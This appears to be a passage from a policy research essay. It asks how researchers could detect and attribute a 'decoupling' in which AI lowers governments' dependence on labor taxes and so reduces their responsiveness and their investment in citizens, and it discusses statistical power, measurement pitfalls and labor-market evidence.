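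School budgets also change slowly because teachers have contracts and parents object when a school closes. Some countries protect school funding by law. Costa Rica's constitution sets a target of at least 8 percent of GDP for public education, even though enrollment has dropped by 115,000 since 2022. A government might therefore lose its economic reason to educate children many years before its school spending fell. Reporting lags would add to the delay, since the OECD data available in September 2026 ended in 2023.

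## What pattern would show decoupling, and how soon could it be seen?

The clearest sign of decoupling would be a lasting fall in one country's dependence on labor taxes, followed within about a decade by policy that follows public opinion less closely and by less government investment in each child. The fall in dependence could show up in tax data within a year or two. Confirming that the government had become less responsive would take at least nine years from when the decline began, even with better data than any country now collects.

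### Reading the three measures together

Each measure can easily fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If each had a 20 percent chance of doing so in a given decade, independently of the others, about half of countries would show at least one fall, but fewer than 1 percent would show all three. In practice the chances are not independent, because a debt crisis, for example, could lead a government to raise sales taxes, cut school budgets and override voters all at once. Even so, a fall in all three measures deserves far more attention than a fall in one.

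In the table below, "investment in people" means public spending per child, measured both adjusted for inflation and relative to national income per person. "Falling" means a decline that lasts several years and that tax reforms or commodity prices do not explain.

| Labor-tax dependence | Responsiveness | Investment in people | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | Falling | Decoupling, especially if the tax measure fell first |
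| Falling | Falling | Steady | Citizens are losing influence but still receive services, much as in the richer Gulf states |
| Falling | Steady | Falling | Voters chose the cuts, or somebody shaped their opinions |
| Falling | Steady for less than ten years | Steady for less than ten years | A possible cause with no effect so far, which is an early warning |
| Falling | Steady for more than ten years | Steady for more than ten years | Strong evidence against the disempowerment argument |
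| Steady | Falling | Falling | Political decline with another cause, or a state that needs fewer soldiers and officials |
| Steady | Falling | Steady | Gridlock, or a change in what pollsters ask |
| Steady | Steady | Falling | Aging, public debt or cheaper teaching |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | No sign of decoupling |

The order of events matters most for taxes and responsiveness. If responsiveness fell years before the government's revenue changed, lost tax leverage could not be the cause. School spending could plausibly fall at any point, because a government might stop investing in skills it expects AI to replace.

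The strongest evidence against the argument would be a country where AI lowered dependence on labor taxes by 20 percentage points or more, and responsiveness and investment in people then held steady for over ten years. The lag in oil states is roughly five to ten years. One such country might be an exception, as Norway is among oil producers, but several, including some with weak institutions, would be hard to reconcile with the argument.

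Defenders of the argument could reply, as Drago and Laine do, that incentives prevail only in the long run. But nobody can test that claim until its defenders set a deadline. Ten years is a reasonable first one, although it comes from data on regimes, and responsiveness could change faster or slower.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose that congruence falls from 55 to 45 percent. The measured rate also moves by chance, so researchers need enough decisions to tell a real fall from luck. They usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call the test's power, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when nothing has happened. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the congruence rates in the two periods, the number of issues they need in each period is

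$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a fall from 55 to 45 percent, $n$ is about 390.

*Collective Representation in Congress* covers 103 issues in 17 years, or about six a year, so each period would have to last about 64 years. Gilens's data contain about 81 proposals a year. At that rate each period would take about five years, plus the four years he allowed for the government to act on a proposal.

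| Fall in congruence | Issues needed in each period | Years at 6 a year | Years at 81 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 50 percent | 1,560 | 258 | 19 |
| 55 to 45 percent | 390 | 64 | 5 |
| 55 to 35 percent | 93 | 15 | 1 |

Collecting more data in future can't make up for a small baseline sample. The old congruence rate is estimated from only 103 issues, so even with unlimited new data, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall only if it were about 14 points or more. Gilens's 1,779 proposals give a much more precise baseline, and about 220 new proposals would be enough for comparison. But his data end in 2002, so a fall since then could have happened long before modern AI.

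The same arithmetic applies to showing that congruence has not changed. If measured congruence were 55 percent in each of two periods of 103 issues, the difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a true fall of ten points would still be possible. With 390 issues in each period, the margin would be about 7 points. Chance could also explain much of the movement of American congruence between 40 and 60 percent, because each four-year average for recent years rests on about 24 issues and has a margin of error of about 20 points.

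These calculations assume, too optimistically, that every issue is an independent test. Repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, appears four times among the 103 issues, as does raising the minimum wage. Party control also affects many bills at once. Among popular bills that did not divide the parties' voters, Congress did what the majority wanted close to two-thirds of the time when one party held both chambers, but only about 40% of the time when control was split.

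Suppose that changes like these make the true congruence rate vary from one two-year Congress to another, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 points. If researchers study $m$ issues in each Congress, the number of Congresses they need in each period is roughly

$$k = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{0.2475}{m}\right),$$

where 0.2475 is $0.55 \times 0.45$. With 162 issues per Congress, as in Gilens's data, $k$ is a little over 6, which means nearly 13 years per period instead of five. Studying more issues would help only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number, $k$ would be about 4, or eight years, because researchers would still have to average over several different Congresses.

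Congruence is also only a stand-in for responsiveness, and the two can change by different amounts. The speaker in a PolicyEd talk (2023) says that congruence has declined since the 1970s and that responsiveness has declined much less. Measuring a change in responsiveness directly takes more data. Suppose the slope $\beta$ halves from 0.5 to 0.25, about a third of proposals pass, and support has a standard deviation of 20 points across proposals. To detect this change, researchers would need roughly 1,400 proposals in each period, or 17 years' worth at Gilens's rate.

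### Pooling countries, states and cities

Researchers could shorten the wait by studying many governments at once. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, matched about 3,000 policy proposals from 30 European countries with what governments did over the following years. *A Man's World?* (2023), which compares how well policy represents women and men, uses 4,758 observations from 43 countries over 40 years. At that rate, about 119 a year, researchers would have 390 observations in just over three years.

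But those 4,758 observations come from only 152 survey questions, each of which appears about 31 times. If a war led twenty governments to raise military spending in the same year, counting twenty separate decisions would exaggerate the evidence. The problem is more extreme in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2024), which compared 4,094 votes by American state legislators with referendum results in their districts. Referendums record what voters actually chose, and 66 percent of the legislators' votes matched the local majority. These legislative votes concerned only 32 laws in nine states, however, and legislators' ideology explained them better than constituents' opinions did. Colleagues with similar views would tend to vote the same way, so the data contain far fewer than 4,094 independent tests.

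Pooling also assumes that AI affects all the governments similarly. If congruence fell by 10 points in five of 30 countries and nowhere else, the average would fall by less than 2 points. Detecting that would take about 14,000 proposals in each period. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance to compare countries where labor-tax dependence had fallen a lot with countries where it had not.

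They would also have to keep the mix of countries the same. Persson and Sundell measured congruence as the average share of people who got the outcome they wanted. Among people with low incomes, it was just over 50 percent in Switzerland, compared with about 58 percent in Denmark and Portugal. Adding more Swiss polls would therefore lower the overall average even if no government had changed its behavior. Defying 90 percent of the public lowers this measure much more than defying 51 percent, so a government that began to ignore large majorities would stand out sooner.

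Caughey and Warshaw, in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used data from 1936 to 2014 and found that American states had become more responsive over time. State policy moved toward public opinion gradually, with large shifts building up over many years. A loss of responsiveness might appear just as slowly in the full set of laws in force, because laws from more responsive years would remain on the books. Researchers would see it sooner by looking only at new decisions.

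Cities could supply hundreds more cases, as municipalities did in Colombia. But neither cities nor American states command a national army, and the US federal government collects most of the country's taxes on work. Studying local governments could show whether a new source of revenue makes officials less attentive to citizens, but not what happens when a national government needs its citizens less in every respect.

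### How the measures could stay high while influence falls

Responsiveness and congruence compare policy with what people tell pollsters they want. If people in power can change what the public wants, both measures could stay high while citizens lose influence. Suppose a government plans ten policies, each with 40 percent support. It runs a campaign that raises support for each to 55 percent before pollsters ask about them, then adopts all ten. All ten policies would match majority opinion, even though the government didn't change its plans.

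Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape public opinion as well as policy, and AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture. They offer no measurements of either effect. Evidence on how much political leaders shape opinion today is mixed. *A Man's World?* notes that people take cues from the parties they support. But *Collective Representation in Congress* cites research by Daniel Hopkins, who found that opinion on the Affordable Care Act did not change even after its benefits arrived, and that describing the law differently in experiments rarely changed opinion much. National opinion is usually stable, so manipulating it wholesale looks difficult.

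AI systems might be more persuasive than politicians because they can tailor an argument to each person who consults them. The danger would be greatest if one government or a few companies controlled most of those systems, since people would then hear less from the other side.

Researchers can partly guard against this by comparing policy with opinion from several years earlier. In the invented example, polls taken before the campaign would give a congruence rate of zero. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Most Americans opposed repealing the Affordable Care Act in 2012, 55 percent favored repeal in 2014, and a majority has opposed it again since 2017. Whether Congress followed the public in any of those years depends on which year's poll researchers use.

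Polls also leave out most of what legislatures do. *Collective Representation in Congress* reports that Paul Burstein randomly sampled 60 bills from the Congress of 1989 and 1990 and found polls on only about one in five of the issues. The issues without polls could include some that matter most for disempowerment, such as who controls a police surveillance system or whether soldiers must approve an automated strike.

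A legislature could also keep voting while deciding less and less. Suppose it votes on 50 ordinary issues and 50 that concern AI companies and the security forces, and it follows the majority on 60 percent of the first kind and 50 percent of the second. Overall congruence is 55 percent. If officials begin to settle the second kind in private and pollsters stop asking about them, measured congruence rises to 60 percent even though the public has lost its influence over half the issues. Enns thinks control of the agenda probably explains more of America's unequal outcomes than differences in responsiveness do.

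Leaders can also hide unpopular measures inside popular bills. *Collective Representation in Congress* found that only 12 percent of people supported every provision of the 2017 tax law when asked about each one separately, but 56 percent preferred the whole package to existing law. A government that packaged its bills carefully could match majority opinion on its bills while including many provisions that most people disliked.

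Pollsters could detect a shrinking agenda by asking the same questions every year, whether or not a legislature was considering them, and by asking about a random sample of bills. Researchers could also count how often the problems people call most important reach a vote. These steps would help less if officials kept holding votes but relied on AI systems for the substance of their decisions, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues raise. In that case, researchers would need records of who proposed and drafted each policy.

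Autocracies can look responsive without giving citizens any power to remove their rulers. Miller (2015), in *Elections, information, and policy responsiveness in autocratic regimes*, found that ruling parties increased education spending after bad election results, even when they were unlikely to lose office. Such a government could score well on both responsiveness and investment in people, then stop making concessions once it no longer feared discontent. Satisfaction surveys would not show that its responsiveness depended on that fear. The political scientist Yingnan Joseph Zhou writes that public opinion often favors authoritarian governments, which he attributes to fast economic growth. An AI boom could make a government popular in the same way.

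### Whether to wait for responsiveness to fall

Suppose a government begins collecting large sums from AI companies in 2030. If the lag were similar to the one in oil states, responsiveness would drop noticeably between 2035 and 2040. With data as rich as Gilens's, researchers would need about five years of new proposals and another four years to see whether the government adopted them. They could therefore confirm the drop between 2044 and 2049, but they could see the change in revenue in tax records by about 2032.

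Researchers could avoid some of that delay. A warning can be useful at a higher error rate than scientific journals usually accept. If researchers tested only for a fall and accepted a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, they would need about 140 issues in each period to detect a ten-point drop in congruence. That is less than two years of proposals at Gilens's rate. They could also check outcomes at the end of each government's term, as Persson and Sundell did alongside their five-year check, though they would then miss policies that took longer to pass.

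Even a faster test might detect a fall in responsiveness only after the best chance to fix the problem had passed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment could undermine the usual ways societies correct their mistakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that people in armed forces might not notice small losses of control until they had already handed over authority. It suggests that forecasting methods or long-running studies could reveal the trend before the worst effects.

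That conclusion assumes that lost influence is hard to regain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between how much influence people have now and their chance of regaining what they have lost, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring that influence remain. If congruence in a democracy fell to 45 percent, voters could still replace the government at the next election. The three proposed measures provide little evidence about whether voters would succeed.

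Researchers would therefore also need to track whether leaders still give up office when they lose and still obey the courts. The Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* reports that standard datasets are often slow to record such changes, and describes a tool that follows coups, attacks on courts and evasions of term limits almost as they happen. If a government weakened its courts while coming to depend less on labor taxes, that would be cause for concern well before anyone could measure a change in responsiveness.

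A fall in labor-tax dependence is too weak a signal to justify, on its own, something as costly as blocking companies from automating work. It could give early warning, because a government's incentives may change before its behavior does. But the measure has produced false alarms, and in an established democracy even a real fall could have close to no effect on how the government behaves.

It is strong enough to justify precautions that would be worth having even if the alarm proved false. A government could save its AI revenue in a fund with a spending limit, protect the independence of its courts and election officials, and pay for regular polling on a large, fixed set of issues. The polling is most urgent, because nobody can go back later and ask people what they wanted before their government changed. In autocracies there is less reason to wait for the political measures to change before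 acting, since citizens cannot vote out a government that stops listening.

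## Could a measured change be traced to AI?

Any fall in responsiveness or welfare spending up to the end of 2026 almost certainly had causes other than AI, because AI has not yet had much effect on employment, wages or tax revenue. Attributing a change to AI should become possible for taxes if AI's effects grow, but it will be much harder for the behavior of a national government. Researchers can compare states and industries where AI could do more or less of the work, but they can't make a similar comparison for Congress because the United States has only one.

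### Jobs and pay so far

A quarter of American businesses used AI in late 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of 2026 and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it helped people with their tasks, and only 2 percent said they had cut jobs. However, firms that used AI in more of their departments tended to lose jobs.

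Lichtenberg also reports estimates from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, a count that leaves out jobs they quietly stopped filling. The economists used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, which is less than 0.1 percent of American jobs a year. Employment in the kinds of construction that data centers rely on is 319,000 above the industry's usual trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

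The clearest change is among young people starting out in jobs like programming and customer service. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was thus 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more off. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the records show no widespread job losses.

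Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. Adjusting for education halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. But adjusting for education could also hide a real effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

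Danish data allow a more direct test because they show who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent on users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is fairly strong evidence that something other than AI caused the early Danish decline. But the records stop in December 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own.

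Norway shows no employment gap across the workforce as a whole. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found that private-sector employment grew by 0.1 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI between October 2022 and February 2026, and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed fifth. The paper also describes a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 5.5 percent in the most exposed jobs, partly because the central bank had raised interest rates.

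### The labor share so far

There is less evidence on the labor share, and it is more contradictory. Makridis and Johnston compared American industries across states from 2017 to 2024. Industries whose mix of jobs was one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10 percent higher output by 2024, but only 4.8 percent higher total pay, so workers received a smaller share of output. Makridis and Johnston put the drop in the labor share at five percentage points, but their figures imply a drop of about three from the starting share they give, which is about 60 percent.

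The effects Makridis and Johnston found also began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They attribute the early effects to tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But Copilot was available only as a limited preview until mid-2022, so the uneven recovery from the pandemic seems a more likely cause of changes that early.

*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses AI patents since 2000 to estimate that AI may have lowered the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent. But patents show where people invent AI, which may not be where employers use it. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* found that Chinese listed companies whose annual reports pointed to more use of AI paid a larger share of their income to workers.

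The recent fall in the labor share looks ordinary for the American economy as a whole. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, puts the labor share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The share followed much the same path in the recoveries of the 1980s and 1990s.

Even if AI had caused the whole 1.6-point drop in the labor share, the political effect should be tiny. At illustrative tax rates of 25 percent on labor and 15 percent on capital, the drop would lower the share of tax revenue that comes from labor by about 1.4 points. Based on the benchmark from oil states, that would reduce a country's score on the 100-point democracy scale by less than one point.

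### Rival explanations

Other forces regularly move all three measures, and most of them leave some trace that AI would not.

| Cause | Likely effect | How to tell it from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization and divided government | Popular bills stall, so responsiveness falls | Popular bills pass again once one party controls both chambers |
| Trade | Factories move abroad, so the labor share and labor-tax dependence fall | Losses are concentrated in manufacturing rather than office work |
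| Market concentration | Dominant firms keep more profit, so the labor share falls | The fall also appears in industries that use little AI |
| Tax law | Labor-tax dependence moves in either direction | The change begins when new rates take effect, while the labor share holds steady |
| Aging | Pension spending rises and school budgets shrink | The change matches population forecasts from years earlier |
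| Public debt | Interest payments squeeze other spending | Cuts follow interest rates and also hit programs unrelated to work |
| Party control | Benefits rise or fall after an election | The change reverses when the other party wins |

Market concentration is the hardest of these to separate from AI. Liberty Street Economics lists the rise of "superstar" firms and higher markups (the gap between prices and costs) among the suspected reasons for the labor share's long decline. If AI helped a few large companies become more dominant, concentration would be one of the ways AI lowered the labor share.

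AI could also cause spending cuts that the disempowerment argument does not explain. Harris and colleagues expect that an AI boom could push up interest rates, making government debt more expensive, and start an arms race that raises defense spending. A government might then cut school budgets to pay for both, even though it needed its citizens as much as before. Researchers therefore have to show both that AI caused a change and that it did so by making citizens less important to the government.

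### The American benefit cuts of July 2025

In July 2025, the United States cut health care and food aid for people with low incomes, much as the disempowerment argument would predict. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to reduce federal spending over ten years by roughly $900 billion on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for this group, and by about $187 billion on food aid. It also expected the law to leave 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034. Many of them would be working-age adults, whose health a government has reason to protect while it needs their labor. In most polls before the vote, more Americans opposed the bill than supported it, so the law also looks like a lapse in responsiveness.

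Party control explains the cuts better. No Democrat in either chamber voted for the law, and only five Republicans voted against it. Republicans had tried to cut Medicaid by a similar amount in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and failed by a few votes in the Senate. They won both chambers and the presidency in 2024 and tried again. Worry about the national debt is a weaker explanation, because the cuts helped pay for extending earlier tax cuts and the budget office expected the law as a whole to add more than $3 trillion to deficits.

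The timing doesn't fit AI either. In mid-2025, only about 9 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, although the question was narrower than the one it asks now. The federal government had not yet begun to rely less on taxes from workers, so AI could have had an effect only through lawmakers who expected that to happen.

The law suggests that they did not. It requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, which would be an odd demand from a government that expected to stop needing workers. The requirement may have been mainly a way to save money, since the budget office expected it to reduce Medicaid spending by more than $300 billion. But Trump's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, evidently still thought of recipients as a source of labor, because four days after he signed the law she suggested that automation and able-bodied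 adults on Medicaid could together replace deported farmworkers.

The votes are also evidence against AI as the cause. If AI had made representatives less concerned about their constituents, support for the cuts should have been strongest in the districts with the most jobs exposed to AI. Those districts have many college-educated office workers and tend to elect Democrats, who all voted against the cuts.

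The same law also exempted some tips and overtime pay from federal income tax, which lowers labor-tax dependence. It let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which raises that dependence. One law can therefore change all three measures within a year or two, so researchers who see them fall together should first check whether one law caused the drop.

### Comparing places with different jobs

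The most promising way to isolate AI's effect is to compare places where it could do more or less of the existing work, before and after it arrived. Researchers begin by giving each occupation an exposure score. A common one estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time, and gives half weight to tasks that would also need extra software. In Hernæs and Kostøl's list, cleaners score 0.03, general office clerks 0.60 and software developers 0.77. A state's exposure, $E_i$, is the average score of its jobs before AI spread. Researchers then estimate

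$$y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \,(E_i \times \text{Post}_t) + e_{i,t},$$

where $y$ is an outcome such as labor-tax dependence and $\text{Post}_t$ equals 1 after AI arrives and 0 before. As in the studies of oil, $\alpha_i$ is each state's baseline and $\lambda_t$ covers whatever affects all states in a given year. The coefficient $\beta$ shows how much more the outcome changes in exposed states.

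Suppose office jobs score 0.6 and manual jobs score 0.1. In state A, 60 percent of people have office jobs, so its exposure is 0.40. In state B, 40 percent do, so its exposure is 0.30. Both states get 40 percent of their revenue from taxes on wages before AI arrives. Five years later, that share is 36 percent in A and 39 percent in B. The share fell 3 points more in A, where exposure is 0.1 higher, so $\beta$ is −30.

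This reasoning assumes that the two states would have changed by the same amount without AI. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) compares neighborhoods, and makes a similar assumption more plausible in two ways. It measures the neighborhoods' exposure in 2018, before ChatGPT could have changed their mix of jobs, and it adjusts for three other economic shocks that might have hit the same neighborhoods.

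### How the comparison could mislead

Comparisons like this miss any effect that AI has equally in every state. If AI lowered the wage-tax share by an extra 5 points in both states, the estimate of $\beta$ would not change. One could try to estimate the total effect by assuming that AI has no effect on a state with no exposed jobs. A $\beta$ of −30 would then mean that AI had lowered the share by 12 points in state A and 9 points in state B. But the shares fell by only 4 points and 1 point, so something else would have had to raise both by 8 points, and one cannot tell from the data whether anything did.

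Political outcomes are harder to trace to AI. Researchers could compare states to see whether legislatures in those more exposed to AI had become less responsive to voters, but this wouldn't show whether Congress had. They could also compare countries, but the rich countries with good data are adopting AI at about the same time.

Exposed places and jobs also differed from others before AI arrived, so comparing them can mislead. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2023, wages in American occupations grew 6.5 percentage points less for each additional unit on its scale of exposure to AI. But a gap of 3.9 points already existed between 2015 and 2019, and the remaining 2.7 points could be due to chance. The pandemic further complicates the comparison because people in exposed jobs could more often work from home. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI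 Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work accounts for the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Remote work also directly affects a state government's tax receipts, since some people moved to another state and kept their jobs.

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, not what employers use it for. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a convincing test needs data on actual use. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and successful firms may adopt it sooner, so comparing firms that use AI with those that don't has its own bias. Makridis and Johnston add that such comparisons miss industry-wide effects, such as new firms opening because AI has made an area's programmers more productive.

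Governments may also act on forecasts of AI's effects before those effects occur. American workers surveyed by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) points to two early responses: a California executive order of May 2026 to prepare workers and businesses for disruption, and a bill from Senators Warner and Hawley to count the jobs lost to AI. If the most exposed states spent more on training before many jobs disappeared, comparing them with less exposed states would suggest that AI made governments more generous. The extra spending would be a real effect of expecting AI, but it might reverse once the feared job losses occurred. Tax reforms made in anticipation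 of AI would distort the comparison similarly if exposed states adopted them first.

An exposure comparison works better for lost wages than for new profits, because the profits often appear somewhere else. Suppose an insurer in Ohio replaces its clerks with software from a Californian company. Ohio loses income tax on the clerks' pay. The software company may book its profit abroad, a form of tax avoidance that Price and Suresh want Congress to stop. If the company's shares rise, investors pay capital gains tax wherever they live. California has many exposed jobs and many shareholders in AI companies, so its income tax receipts could rise even as employers there cut jobs. Researchers therefore need to track tax receipts from profits and capital gains instead of inferring them from the local mix of jobs.

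A recession could combine several of these problems. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Even without AI, downturns reduce tax receipts, raise spending on benefits and often bring a new party to power. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI might not isolate AI's effect, because exposure is correlated with sensitivity to the wider economy (*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 2026).

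### Evidence that would make the case stronger

Several further kinds of evidence would make attribution more convincing, and researchers could begin collecting most of it now.

The order of events is the easiest to check. If AI caused the change, employers would have adopted it before the labor share and tax receipts fell, and policy and spending would have changed only after that, unless officials were acting on forecasts. In the United States, official figures for the labor share and state tax receipts come out every quarter, while those for school spending take about two years to appear. The Census Bureau measured AI adoption by asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A researcher who ignored the new question would see a jump in adoption that was partly due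 to the wording.

Larger changes in states with more exposure to AI would also help link those changes to AI, especially if they grew steadily with exposure across many states. American data are already good enough to test this for jobs, taxes and school budgets, but not for responsiveness. Caughey and Warshaw's data on state policy and opinion end in 2014, so someone would have to match a decade of newer state laws with polls before comparing states.

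The nine American states that do not tax wages, including Texas and Florida, offer a more specific test. When AI replaces an office worker in Texas, the state loses no income tax. If states exposed to AI job losses cut their school budgets when they had an income tax, but equally exposed states without one did not, lost tax revenue would be a likely reason. Researchers could then look at states whose total revenue had held up. School cuts there would fit the disempowerment argument much better, because they would suggest a loss of interest in citizens rather than a shortage of money. But Texas would still lose sales tax if workers who lost their jobs spent less, and with only nine states that do not tax wages, local politics could distort the result.

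Researchers should also use existing budget data to check two outcomes that AI should not affect. The first is earlier school spending. If it was already falling behind in exposed states between 2015 and 2019, AI did not start the decline. The second is spending that a government would want even if it didn't need its citizens' work, such as the upkeep of its own offices. If exposed states cut that as sharply as they cut schools, they were probably just short of money.

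The most persuasive evidence of disempowerment would be documents in which officials weigh their citizens' reduced importance. Paglayan could make her case about Chile's schools partly because politicians there had said they wanted schools to teach obedience. A modern equivalent might be a budget memo that recommends closing a college because AI will do its graduates' jobs. Legislative debates and many budget papers are public, and researchers can search them by computer, but cabinet papers often stay secret for twenty years or more. Officials may also never write such reasoning down, because a government can neglect schools without anyone deciding that children no longer matter. Failing to find such documents would therefore be only weak evidence against disempowerment.

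American researchers most lack a record of which firms use AI and what then happens to their workers. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reports that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not connect the answers to their employees' later jobs and pay. The Department of Labor has instructions to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*. The hub could start linking firms' AI use to their workers' jobs and pay. Denmark has already done so for 11 occupations, and its records could show whether AI was reducing taxable pay well before they could show any effect on Danish politics.
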